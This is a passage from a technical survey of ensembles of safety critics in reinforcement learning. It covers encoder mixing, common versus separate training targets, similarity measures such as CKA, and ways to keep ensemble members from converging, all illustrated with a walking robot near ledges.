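Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With all three methods, the mixed ensemble passed 77% of safe actions, compared with 70% for VC1 alone, but both flagged about 81% of unsafe ones. With iDBF, the mixed ensemble flagged fewer unsafe actions than VC1 alone, 69% compared with 73%. A builder who mainly wants to avoid joint misses therefore benefits less from the mixed ensemble than the balanced accuracies suggest.

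The benefit also depended on how the filters' outputs were combined. With equal-weight averaging, mixed encoders did worse than VC1 alone in three of the four comparisons. With all three methods, the share of unsafe actions flagged fell from 69% to 54%, close to the 51% for CLIP alone. This would happen if the CLIP filters produced larger numbers and dominated the average. Voting removes differences in scale because each filter has one vote.

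To test the filters on unfamiliar data, Tabbara and Sibai trained them on four simulated towns and withheld three others. They reported how much each ensemble reduced the loss compared with its average member. For SABLAS filters that voted on actions, the reduction was 10.7% in the familiar towns and 9.4% in the withheld ones. For iDBF filters, it was 2.4% and 0.9%. The ensembles kept some advantage, but the withheld towns had similar accident patterns, so the test was fairly mild. All the filters in this test used the VC1 encoder, so it remains unknown whether mixing encoders helps on unfamiliar data.

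### Larger networks can disagree less

A builder could also use extra computing power to make each member larger, but Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that this can make the members more alike.

The effect is easiest to see in a nested ensemble. Suppose a builder divides twenty critics into five groups of four, averages the predictions in each group and measures the spread between the five averages. Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the critics don't share. If each critic's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between errors is 0.9, the typical spread falls from 0.32 to 0.16, but each group's typical error is still 0.96. Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers in this way. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on unfamiliar images, and their disagreement became a slightly worse signal for detecting those images.

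Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles a nested ensemble. To test for the loss of disagreement, he trained ten-member ensembles on handwritten digits and ran them on pictures of clothing. He measured disagreement by mutual information, which is zero when every member gives the same class probabilities.

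| Width of hidden layers | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | Detection of clothing (area under the ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32× | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

In the wider networks, disagreement on clothing roughly halved, but disagreement on familiar digits fell even faster, so these networks were slightly better at ranking images by familiarity. In a safety filter, a threshold on the spread, or a value of *k*, chosen for narrow critics could therefore be far too lenient for wide ones.

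Fellaji and Pennerath independently reported the same loss of disagreement in 2024. According to Kirsch, their ensembles also became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar data after training on colour photographs, though not after training on digits. So the improvement in the table may not extend to harder images.

The explanation is less certain than the measurements. Kirsch made ten subnetworks from one wide network by switching off different weights, and they disagreed nearly as much as the members of a normally trained ensemble. He notes that this fits his hypothesis but does not prove it. He also suggests that infinitely wide networks would all compute the same function. This suggestion conflicts with the wide-network formula in the previous section, where each member keeps a remainder of its initial function even at infinite width. Disagreement on clothing stayed level between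 32× and 128×, which is at least compatible with that formula.

Separate networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to width. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining each point's features with those of its neighbours. Independently trained members made very similar predictions. On most datasets, a five-member ensemble raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 1% in classification and about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. The gains followed the same pattern with ten members and were no better on shifted data. Vieira and colleagues link the agreement to this architecture's smoothing, which new random weights do not remove. This is an argument for varying the architecture,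 although they did not test mixed ensembles.

### Spending a fixed budget

For a critic that takes joint angles and speeds as input, separate networks are usually worth the extra training time. With four members, a shared network with separate heads would save only about 30% of that time, based on measurements by Ghasemipour and colleagues, and the members could no longer learn different features. Using 64 separate networks is harder to justify when errors are strongly correlated, though it was worthwhile in the large ant maze.

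With camera images, the choice is usually between adding members to one encoder and adding a second encoder. As an invented example, suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 between members that share an encoder and 0.5 between members that don't. Ten members on one encoder have a typical spread of 0.32 and a typical error of 0.95. If five of them move to a second encoder, the average correlation falls to 0.68, the spread rises to 0.57 and the error falls to 0.84. A second encoder can therefore help more than many extra members. It has to be good enough to justify including its members in the ensemble, and the builder should put all the outputs on a common scale before computing their average or spread.

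If resources allow only one encoder, freezing it and training separate small networks on its features is a reasonable compromise, provided that the features retain information about the hazards that matter. A builder can check this before training any critic by comparing the feature vectors of a few photographs of ledges with those of ordinary floors. Latent safety filters, covered in a later section, also depend on features that retain this information.

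Heads on a trainable trunk are a reasonable choice when the network is too large to train more than once. The spread of their predictions may still rank familiar situations by difficulty, but it is a poor basis for trusting the critic at a ledge. A MIMO network with two members needs nearly as little compute, though two predictions give only a rough estimate of the spread. Batch Ensembles are the hardest of the three to justify, because they save much less time than memory and their members barely disagreed in the one direct test.

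Members can be too large or too small. When Tabbara and Sibai gave single VC1 filters eight to ten times as many weights, balanced accuracy fell from 0.71–0.73 to 0.67–0.70, perhaps because the larger filters overfitted the limited data. To make 64 separate critics practical on another set of control tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues used networks about one-sixtieth the size of those in competing methods. The small networks matched or beat those methods on every task except making a simulated humanoid run, which seemed to need the larger networks.

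## Choosing a common or a separate learning target

Five critics that share no weights can still become too alike through their training targets. Each target includes a prediction for the next state, and the builder has to choose whether that prediction comes from all five critics combined or only from the critic being trained. A combined prediction removes the critics' disagreement about the next state from the target, while separate predictions pass that disagreement back to earlier states.

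### Three ways to build the target

Each member has its own slowly updated copy, written $\bar Q_i$ for member *i*. Let $\bar m$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and spread of the copies' predictions for the next state *s′* and the policy's next action *a′*. A separate target uses only the member's own copy:

$$y_i = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar Q_i(s',a')$$

A common mean target gives every member the same label:

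$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar m(s',a')$$

A common cautious target also gives every member the same label, but replaces the mean with the upper bound or the maximum:

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bigl[\bar m + k\bar\sigma\bigr]\qquad\text{or}\qquad y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\max_i \bar Q_i(s',a')$$

Most research on this choice concerns critics that predict reward, where a cautious estimate is a low one. Designers use the mean minus *k* times the spread, or the minimum. Ghasemipour and colleagues reviewed the literature on reward critics and found that a common cautious target was the usual choice. For critics that predict cost, a cautious estimate is a high one. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), for example, discards the highest predicted outcomes when it trains reward critics and the lowest when it trains cost critics.

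### A chain of three states

Suppose the robot's data contain two harmless steps, one from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and one from $s_2$ to $s_3$. An operator then switched the robot off, so no recorded transition starts at $s_3$. For the policy's action at $s_3$, the five critics predict 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.40 and a spread of 0.28. Suppose also that training fits each critic exactly to its target at $s_1$ and $s_2$.

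With separate targets, the member that predicts 0.8 at $s_3$ learns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at $s_2$ and 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65 at $s_1$. The member that predicts 0 learns 0 at both states. The table compares these values with those from the common targets, using *k* = 1.

| Target | Mean at $s_2$ | Spread at $s_2$ | Mean at $s_1$ | Spread at $s_1$ | Upper bound at $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
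| Common mean | 0.36 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Common upper bound | 0.61 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Common maximum | 0.72 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the ensemble with the common mean target lets the robot step forward from $s_1$, even if the filter uses the upper bound, because the mean is the same as with separate targets but the spread is zero. The common upper-bound target blocks the step, with the same value of 0.55 as separate targets. Its spread is also zero, so if the filter had a separate limit on the spread, that limit would not be exceeded at $s_1$.

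The zero spread causes other problems. All five members output 0.55 at $s_1$, and they would output the same number if the data had shown a well-measured risk of 0.55. An engineer therefore can't tell from the outputs whether the robot needs more data or should avoid the place. A common target also fixes the value of *k* during training, so the engineer has to retrain the critics to change it. With separate targets, the engineer can raise *k* to 2 after training, which raises the upper bound at $s_1$ to 0.78.

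*Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) uses an arrangement between a common and a separate target. Each update picks one output head at random and trains it on a target computed from the other heads. The paper still treats disagreement among the heads as an estimate of uncertainty. If the target were the average of the other four predictions in the chain, the member that predicted 0 at $s_3$ would learn from 0.5, and the member that predicted 0.8 would learn from 0.3. The spread would be only 0.06 at $s_2$ and 0.01 at $s_1$.

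A common target does not remove the disagreement at $s_3$ itself. This may be why Hou and colleagues could use disagreement to locate a region missing from the data, even though their five cost critics share one target. They keep the critics different by dropping each training sample from each critic's loss with a probability of 20%. But all the critics still learn towards the same value, so the random dropping does not pass disagreement back to earlier states.

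None of these targets helps if all five critics make the same error at $s_3$. *RE-SAC* (2026), which trains critics to control a bus fleet, shows for reward that the gap between a common mean target and a common minimum target equals γ times the difference between the members' mean and their minimum. An error that all members share cancels out of this difference, so it adds no caution.

### Why fitting one target removes the spread

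Osband and colleagues proved a lemma that describes the loss of spread in general terms. Let *Y* be an uncertain target with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Let *X* be the trained prediction, with mean μ and variance σ², both of which training can adjust. If *X* and *Y* are independent, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X-Y)^2\bigr]=(\mu-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_Y^2$$

Training can't change the last term. It reduces the other two to zero by setting μ = $\mu_Y$ and σ = 0, so the trained prediction has the right mean but no uncertainty. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a system that always moves from one state to the next without reward. The first state should then be exactly as uncertain as the second, but the trained prediction has no uncertainty.

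The lemma was aimed at methods that learn a probability distribution over a network's weights, but it applies equally to an ensemble that draws each target at random from the members' copies. At $s_2$, every member would then receive the labels 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.72 equally often and settle at their average of 0.36. Random targets preserve the spread only if each member learns from the same source every time.

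Separate targets provide that consistency. Member *i* minimises the squared difference between its prediction and its own target, so the best solution copies that target exactly, including its difference from the other members' targets. The last member's predictions of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 along the chain then fit together as one possible account of the risk. Osband and colleagues say this is why their ensemble carries uncertainty over several steps.

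Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note the same weakness in their own method, which trains a distribution of predictions towards one common target. Without a further restriction, the loss allows the distribution to shrink to a single point. They suggest stopping training early, adding a penalty that keeps the distribution wide, or using a prior.

### What the wide-network theorem adds

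The chain has only one unseen state and one path to it. Real data contain thousands of transitions, and a network's prediction at one next state depends on the targets for many of those transitions. Ghasemipour and colleagues worked out how the two kinds of target affect predictions in that case, for infinitely wide networks.

Their theorem builds on the regression formula given earlier. Let *C* be the matrix of that formula's label weights, with one row for each recorded next state, and let $d_i$ be the list of member *i*'s remainders at the same states. After one round of training on targets $y_i$, member *i*'s predictions at the next states are $C y_i + d_i$.

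With separate targets, each round inserts the member's previous predictions into its new targets. The remainders therefore pass through *C* again and again, discounted by γ each time. After many rounds, the predictions approach

$$G\,(C c + d_i),\qquad G = 1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$$

where *c* is the list of recorded costs. *G* carries quantities back along the recorded steps, in the way that a fall's cost spreads back to the stumble before it. The difference between a member and the ensemble mean is $G d_i$.

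With a common target, all members receive the same *y* in every round, so they never differ by more than their one-step remainders $d_i$. The caution enters through the target instead. Each round adds *k* times the spread of those remainders, and the following rounds carry that addition back. The original theorem is about reward and subtracts the caution term with *k* = 1. The cost version adds it:

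$$U_{\text{separate}} = G\,C\,c + k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(G\,d_i)^2\bigr]}$$

$$U_{\text{common}} = G\,C\,c + k\,G\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[d_i^{\,2}\bigr]}$$

The squares and roots apply to each state separately. *U* is the ensemble's final upper bound, and $GCc$ is the prediction without caution, which is the same in both equations. A further term fades as training continues, provided that γ times the size of *C* is below 1. If it isn't, training can diverge with either target. The theorem also assumes that attempts never end. For the walking robot, one would cut the link to the next state after each fall, which changes the entries of *G* but not the form of the two equations.

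Separate targets carry back the members' signed differences and then measure their spread. A spread is the square root of an average of squares, so the caution term can't be negative. Common targets measure the spread first and then carry it back through *G*, which can contain negative weights, so the caution term can become negative. Such weights are normal in extrapolation. For example, if a line through two points is extended to the right, raising the left point lowers the line beyond the right point.

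For example, suppose the members' remainders have a spread of 0.05 at one state and 0.20 at another, and are uncorrelated between the two. At the first state, *G* gives that state's remainder a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of −0.8. The prediction without caution is 0.45, so the plain mean would block the action at a threshold of 0.4. With separate targets and *k* = 1, the caution term is the square root of 0.05² + 0.16², or 0.17, which raises the upper bound to 0.62. With a common target, the term is 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11, so the upper bound is only 0.34 and the filter allows the action.

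If all the weights in *G* are positive, common targets err in the other direction, by adding too much. Suppose the step from $s_2$ leads with equal probability to any of ten unseen states, each with a spread of 0.30. Suppose also that the members' differences at these states are uncorrelated. With separate targets, many of the differences cancel, leaving a spread of 0.09 at $s_2$. A common upper-bound target adds 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, three times as much. The two methods agreed in the three-state chain only because the chain had one unseen state with a positive weight.

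### How often the caution term changes sign

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a small simulation to check that the sign can change in practice. They used linear critics, for which the same equations hold, and generated 25 transitions at a time in five episodes of five steps. The states and actions, each with 30 dimensions, and the reward were all random noise. The discount factor was 0.5. They repeated this with 1,000 random seeds and discarded the runs in which γ times the size of *C* was 1 or more. In 221 of the runs, the common target produced a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one recorded next state.

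Because the filter removed some runs, the share among the stable ones is at least 22%. The problem is therefore easy to produce, but this result is weak evidence of how often it would occur in a robot's data, because 25 transitions in 60 dimensions are extremely sparse and one reversed state out of 25 was enough for a run to count.

A second toy problem gave a more favourable result for common targets. A point moves along a line from −1 to 1, and reaching the far right earns reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues removed all recorded transitions that touched the middle third, then evaluated a policy that always moves 0.1 to the right. A useful measure of uncertainty should be small on the right, grow leftward across the gap and stay large on the left, because the policy must cross the gap from there.

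Sixty-four small networks with separate targets produced this pattern. But the common lower-bound and common minimum targets approximated the lower bound of the separate predictions well. If the reward were a hazard, all three methods would probably have given a reasonable warning. As in the three-state chain, every uncertain path led through one region.

The same toy problem shows a limit of the theory. As the networks widened from 32 to 32,768 units under the kind of scaling the theorem assumes, the members' spread became very small, even with separate targets. Under a different scaling that lets very wide networks keep learning new features, the useful pattern persisted at every width. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that feature learning explains the difference but do not claim to have proved it. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the order of operations than about the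 size of the spread in a trained critic.

### Results on ant mazes and locomotion

The benchmark tests changed little besides the target. All versions used separate networks, and according to Ghasemipour and colleagues, only two lines of code differed between the versions with separate targets, a common lower-bound target and a common minimum target.

Both common targets failed completely in every ant maze, whether the ensemble had 4 members or 64. Separate targets at both sizes produced the scores reported earlier, which were better than the best previous method's. The common targets, like the efficient ensembles, were run with fewer random seeds than the separate targets, but it is hard to attribute such a consistent failure to that difference.

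Results in simulated locomotion were less uniform. With 4 members, the common lower-bound target did clearly worse than separate targets and worse than a single critic. According to the paper's main text, the common minimum performed about as well as separate targets at this size, but according to its appendix, it did much worse than separate targets and only as well as a single critic. With 64 members, performance with the common minimum dropped significantly on 7 of the 12 datasets, while performance with separate targets stayed about the same.

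One likely cause of that drop is that the minimum of many predictions is lower than the minimum of a few. *UNIQ* (2026) reports that the expected gap between the mean and the minimum of *N* independent, normally distributed predictions grows roughly with the square root of 2 log *N*. An exact calculation gives a gap of 1.03 standard deviations with 4 members and about 2.3 with 64. A common target subtracts this gap at every step, so the deductions accumulate.

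The effect could be worse for a safety filter. Suppose a robot is on a long walk where the true cost is zero, and imperfect training gives each member an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every state. With 4 members, a common maximum target adds 1.03 × 0.02 on average at each step, which builds up to a predicted cost of 0.21 at a discount of 0.9. With 64 members the predicted cost reaches 0.47, and the filter would block every step on an ordinary floor. With separate targets, errors from different steps partly cancel, and the highest of the 64 predictions would average 0.11.

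A reward critic tolerates a shift in all its predictions better than a cost critic does. *Don't Trade Off Safety* points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the ranking of the actions stays correct. A safety filter compares predictions with a fixed threshold, so adding 0.4 to all of them can change which actions it allows, even if the ranking is perfect. Good locomotion scores with a common target are therefore weak evidence that the same target would suit a cost critic.

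### The case for a common target

Designers introduced common targets to prevent the bias described earlier, which comes from picking the action with the best prediction. They were not trying to measure uncertainty. Suppose ten actions are available at the next state, each with a true cost of 0.30, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten predictions averages 0.15. A critic that repeatedly uses this number in its targets will learn to underestimate the state's cost by half.

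One remedy is to let one critic pick the action and another evaluate it. The second critic's prediction averages the correct 0.30 if the two critics' errors are independent, but only 0.16 if the error correlation is 0.9, in which case the remedy achieves almost nothing. A related method, taking the more cautious of two predictions, has been standard in learning from fixed datasets for years. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such ensembles as intended to make the estimates less correlated before the policy maximises over them.

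That paper also tested two established methods with one critic instead of two, and both performed worse. However, the test removed the slowly updated copies at the same time, so it doesn't show how much using two critics contributed. It also didn't compare a common target with separate ones.

Separate targets do not correct this bias by themselves. Ghasemipour and colleagues address it only later, when they train the policy on the lower bound. The equivalent for a cost critic is training the policy against the upper bound. If the policy minimises the plain mean instead, separate targets give no protection against underestimated costs.

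Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, used the common minimum as the target for locomotion and separate targets for the ant mazes, citing the earlier results as the reason. They argue that common targets fail in the mazes because they are too pessimistic, which keeps the policy from trying the unfamiliar actions it needs. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead emphasise that common targets can become too optimistic.

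The two equations allow both explanations, since the outcome depends on the signs of the weights in *G*. The maze scores cannot distinguish between them, because a policy fails whether it avoids the right route or follows a wrong one. The difference is crucial for a safety filter, because too much pessimism about reward corresponds to false alarms and too much optimism to missed dangers.

Later work has kept the common target and tried to improve it. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) learns during training how cautious the critics' target should be and sets the policy's caution separately. Chenreddy and Delage replace the minimum with a less extreme estimate. The minimum is taken separately for each action, so it can combine one member's prediction for one action with another member's prediction for a different action, even though no member made both predictions. Their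 estimate accounts for how the predictions for different actions vary together and leaves out the most extreme tenth of the members.

The benefit was largest when data were scarce. In a simulated spacecraft landing with 1,000 recorded transitions, the common minimum scored 69 and their estimate 97, on a scale where 100 is the return of a reference policy. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 98 and 104. On a simpler pole-balancing task, the scores at 1,000 transitions were 76 and 79. All these versions used common targets, so the results show that the minimum can be a poor form of caution but don't show whether separate targets would have done better.

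### Matching the target to the filter

If the filter uses the spread, either in an upper bound or with its own limit, separate targets are safer. They require almost nothing extra when the members are separate networks, because every member already has its own copy. If the filter uses only the mean, the wide-network theory predicts the same result from separate targets and a common mean target, but separate targets still let the builder switch to a stricter rule later.

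A common cautious target can suit two to four critics that only need to produce one cautious number. The builder should treat such an ensemble as a single critic with a built-in margin, and check that the margin is small on familiar, harmless steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* averages the members' copies and adds a penalty based on their disagreement. For a safety critic, this penalty works where the members still disagree, but a common mean target leaves little disagreement at states like $s_1$.

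A weakness of separate targets is that they carry back noise as well as useful disagreement. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) studied this in ensembles that add a fixed random function to each member. When such a member learns from its own target, the difference between the random function's values at the next state and the current state acts like a random reward. Repeated training spreads this noise through the predictions.

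One design splits each member into three networks. All members share a base network, which learns the expected return in the usual way. A second network learns to cancel the random function at recorded states, and a third carries whatever the second could not cancel back to earlier states. In the three-state chain, the base would learn 0.36 at $s_2$ and 0.32 at $s_1$, while the third network would separately carry each member's difference from the mean. The spread at $s_1$ would still be 0.23, but noise in the differences could not distort the mean.

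Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the split on data from a partly trained policy that swings up and balances a pole. Compared with ordinary separate targets, the split gave a spread that identified unfamiliar states better and correlated more closely with the actual error, and a mean that was closer to the measured return. Exploration improved when they carried back the absolute size of each difference, so that positive and negative differences no longer cancelled. In a safety critic, the same change would make the filter more cautious and cause more false alarms.

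## Noticing when members converge during training

Five critics with separate networks and separate targets can start out different and still end up giving nearly the same output everywhere. This collapse is easy to miss because disagreement also falls when training succeeds. By the end of training, the critics should agree about the flat floor, but they should agree about ledges only if they have learned something about them.

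### How training brings members together

Several ordinary training choices can reduce disagreement among ensemble members. The reasons to avoid most of them come from how the updates work, since no experiments seem to isolate their effects in safety critics.

Many builders give every member the same batches in the same order. Suppose each critic is linear, so that member *i* outputs $w_i\cdot x$ for a state and action *x*. Training on a target *y* with a small learning rate η adds $\eta(y-w_i\cdot x)x$ to its weights. If two members learn from the same transition and the same target, the difference between their weights, *d*, changes as follows:

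$$d \leftarrow d-\eta\,(d\cdot x)\,x$$

When two members train on the same batch with the same target, the target cancels out of the difference between their predictions. Each update can therefore only shrink that difference, and randomness in the recorded costs doesn't restore it. For example, if three in ten steps on a loose floor tile end in a fall, the estimates of members trained on different batches would drift above and below 0.3 at different times, while those of members trained on identical batches would drift together.

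Neither arrangement changes the part of *d* that is perpendicular to every recorded *x*, which is the part that produces disagreement at unseen states. Weight decay, a common setting, does change it, because it shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage for some combinations of weights but not for the rest. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each update removes three millionths of the perpendicular part, which leaves 5% of it after a million updates. A spread of 0.02 at the ledge would fall to 0.001. Members that share an optimiser and its settings lose their initial differences at the same rate.

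The data can also become more uniform. A robot that learns while it acts usually stores its transitions in a replay buffer, which discards the oldest ones when it is full. If a single policy fills the buffer and gradually stops falling, the recorded falls disappear. The critics then train only on transitions labeled safe, and they can all stop predicting danger after a stumble at the same time.

In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) trained ensembles of 100 output heads to classify small colour photographs. The variance between the heads' class probabilities was high at first and fell almost to zero over long training, though not in every experiment. Their uncertainty measure multiplies the spread by an adjustable *k*, and after the collapse, raising *k* had no effect. Raising *k* would also do little to a safety filter's upper bound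 if its critics converged this way. With a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.001, even *k* = 10 raises the bound only to 0.06. Separate critics may stay different for longer than heads that share a trunk.

### Similar weights, features and outputs

Two critics can have similar weights, similar internal features or similar outputs. Only the outputs enter the spread.

Comparing critics' weights is a poor way to tell how similar their outputs are. Suppose a critic has two hidden units, one that responds to tilt and raises the predicted risk, and one that responds to grip and lowers it. A second critic with the same units in the opposite order differs from the first in every weight but always gives the same output.

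For internal features, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two networks from 0 to 1. Let *X* contain one network's features, with a row for each state and a column for each feature, and let *Y* contain the other network's features for the same states. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

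where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) gives this formula and credits Kornblith and colleagues with validating it for neural networks. Here is a small example with two features per member:

| State | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
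| Slope | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Stumble | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Ledge | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |

For A and B, the numerator is 32 and the denominator is 2.83 × 11.31 = 32, so the CKA is 1. B's features are A's features rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change CKA, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains. For A and C, the numerator is zero, so the CKA is 0. C groups the floor with the slope and the stumble with the ledge, while A places the two items in each pair at opposite ends.

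Members with a high CKA can still have a large spread, because their last layers can use similar features differently. CKA is also misleading when applied to the outputs. For a single output, it equals the squared correlation between two members' predictions. If one critic outputs 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 at four states and another outputs 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.75, their CKA is 1. At a threshold of 0.4, the second critic would block two of the four actions and the first would block none.

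The usual estimate of CKA is also too high on small samples. Two sets of 256 independent random features would score about 0.5 on 256 states and about 0.025 on 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version that is close to zero when two networks agree no more than they would by chance.

### Low returns and similar networks in Catcher

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, measured CKA every 500 episodes while an agent learned Catcher, a simple game of catching falling objects. The agent had two reward critics with a common minimum target and trained for about 3,000 episodes. CKA similarity was fairly low and returns were fairly high after 500 and 2,000 episodes, while similarity was at its highest and returns were at their lowest after 1,000 and 3,000.

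Similarity between the two critics may lower returns. When they agree, their minimum equals either prediction, so the ensemble no longer protects against overestimated rewards. A safety filter that takes the maximum of its critics' predictions would lose its extra caution in the same way.

But the Catcher result is only a correlation, drawn from a few checkpoints in one agent's training. The cause could run the other way, since a policy that gets worse for some other reason may visit fewer kinds of states, and two critics that learn from less varied data are likely to become alike. Similarity can also rise because both networks are accurate. In a preliminary experiment, Sheikh and Bölöni trained two networks of different sizes, with different batch sizes and learning rates, to fit a sine wave. The similarity of their outputs rose from 0% to 98%, as it should when both networks fit the same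 curve.

Another experiment in the paper started all members from the same weights. On Catcher and a second game, the standard ensembles performed about as well as they had with different starting weights. This weakens the case that similarity itself harms performance, though members that start with different weights may soon become just as similar. A later section covers the paper's more direct evidence, which comes from adding loss terms that enforce diversity.

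### Different weights, nearly the same function

In a study of graph networks, Vieira and colleagues found that ensemble members made very similar predictions. To test whether the members had also settled in the same region of weight space, they averaged the members' weights to make a single network. If the members had settled in the same region, this network should have performed at least as well as one member. It generally performed worse, and in regression its predictions were about as inaccurate as a constant guess.

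Averaging the weights of the two-unit critics gives two units that each respond half to tilt and half to grip. The outgoing weights, +1 and −1, average to zero, so the combined critic outputs zero everywhere even though the originals agreed perfectly. A builder who compared only the weights would have concluded that this ensemble was diverse.

Vieira and colleagues also tested shifted data, by training on the parts of two graphs with loosely connected neighbourhoods and testing on the most tightly connected ones. Accuracy dropped sharply. The share of variance that the ensemble explained in the regression task fell from 0.60 to 0.36, and average precision in the classification task fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Yet the members did not disagree enough to be useful, and five of them raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 3% in regression and less than 1% in classification, compared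 with a single network.

In theory, smoothing between neighbours limits how much ensemble members can disagree. Members agree at the training points, so if their differences can change by at most 0.01 per link, those differences cannot exceed 0.02 two links from a training point. Ordinary networks do not have this constraint. On a simple chain of 100 points, ensembles of ordinary networks disagreed freely between training points, while ensembles of deep graph networks barely disagreed.

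A critic that takes joint angles and speeds as input is usually an ordinary network, so the severity of the collapse probably doesn't carry over. It could carry over to critics that use graph networks, for example to coordinate a group of robots. The warning about weights applies to every kind of critic.

### Separate batches, masks and resets

Drawing a separate batch for each member is the easiest precaution, and it adds little time unless the data is slow to load, as camera images can be. But it is a weak precaution, because Sheikh and Bölöni drew separate batches and their networks still became alike. Those networks shared a target, which may have contributed, so the result doesn't show how well separate batches would work with separate targets.

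Bootstrap masks permanently hide some transitions from some members. When a transition enters the buffer, the program gives it a random list of the members that may learn from it. If each of five members has an 80% chance of being on the list, a rare fall stays hidden from at least one of them about two thirds of the time. The list has to stay fixed because, if the program draws a new one at every update, each member eventually learns from every transition, and the effect is much like that of separate batches.

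Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that masks lowered the scores of ensembles in the Atari games they tested. They suggest that each member had too few transitions and effectively smaller batches, but they could not identify the exact cause. They also report that earlier work found masks made hardly any difference in Atari. Both results concern game scores, so they don't show how masks affect the spread of a safety critic.

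Resets are more drastic. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) periodically gave networks new random weights but kept the replay buffer, to correct overfitting to the earliest experience. Resetting a lone agent makes it forget which states are dangerous, so they trained several agents and reset them in turn. The agent reset longest ago scored every agent's proposed action, which made a freshly reset agent's proposals unlikely to be chosen.

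Kim and colleagues tested staggered resets on three simulated navigation tasks with hazards, using two agents that each had a policy, a reward critic and a safety critic. Resetting a lone agent raised returns slightly but caused surges in cost during training. Staggered resets gave higher returns and avoided the surges. They did not report how much the critics disagreed, so the experiment shows that staggered resets can be fairly safe but not that they restore diversity.

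A reset can restore the initial differences that weight decay removed, but the new member still extrapolates from the same data as the others. It also distorts the filter until it has retrained. If four critics each output 0.45 for a dangerous step and a reset one outputs 0, the mean is 0.36 and the filter allows the step. The builder should leave a reset member out of the filter until its error on familiar states matches that of the others.

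### The curse of diversity

Lin and colleagues mainly found that diversity can make individual ensemble members worse. They trained ensembles of ten agents, each with its own policy and critic. The agents took turns playing whole episodes and learned from a shared buffer, so each generated only about a tenth of the data it learned from. In most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated locomotion tasks, the individual agents performed worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. Combining the ten policies by voting or averaging often made up for the loss.

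To find the cause, they trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent generating 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, by about as much as the ensemble members had in Atari. Since both agents saw the same data, the second probably did worse because it is hard to learn from another policy's behaviour. If an agent overestimates the value of an action that the others avoid, it rarely gets to try the action and correct the mistake.

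Using fewer members or sharing layers made the agents more alike, which reduced the problem but also the benefit of voting. Training each agent's features to predict the other agents' values as well as its own worked better. It improved both the individual agents and the combined policy while keeping the networks separate.

Lin and colleagues say that the curse does not apply to ensembles in which only one policy acts, and a typical ensemble of safety critics is of this kind. All five of the walking robot's critics evaluate the same policy, which also generates the data, so making the critics more diverse does not make the data less relevant to any of them. Critics that learn from human demonstrations or an older policy face a similar difficulty, but they all face it equally, and making them more alike would not help. The curse is a concern when each member has its own policy, as in the ensembles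 of Kim and colleagues.

### What to log during training

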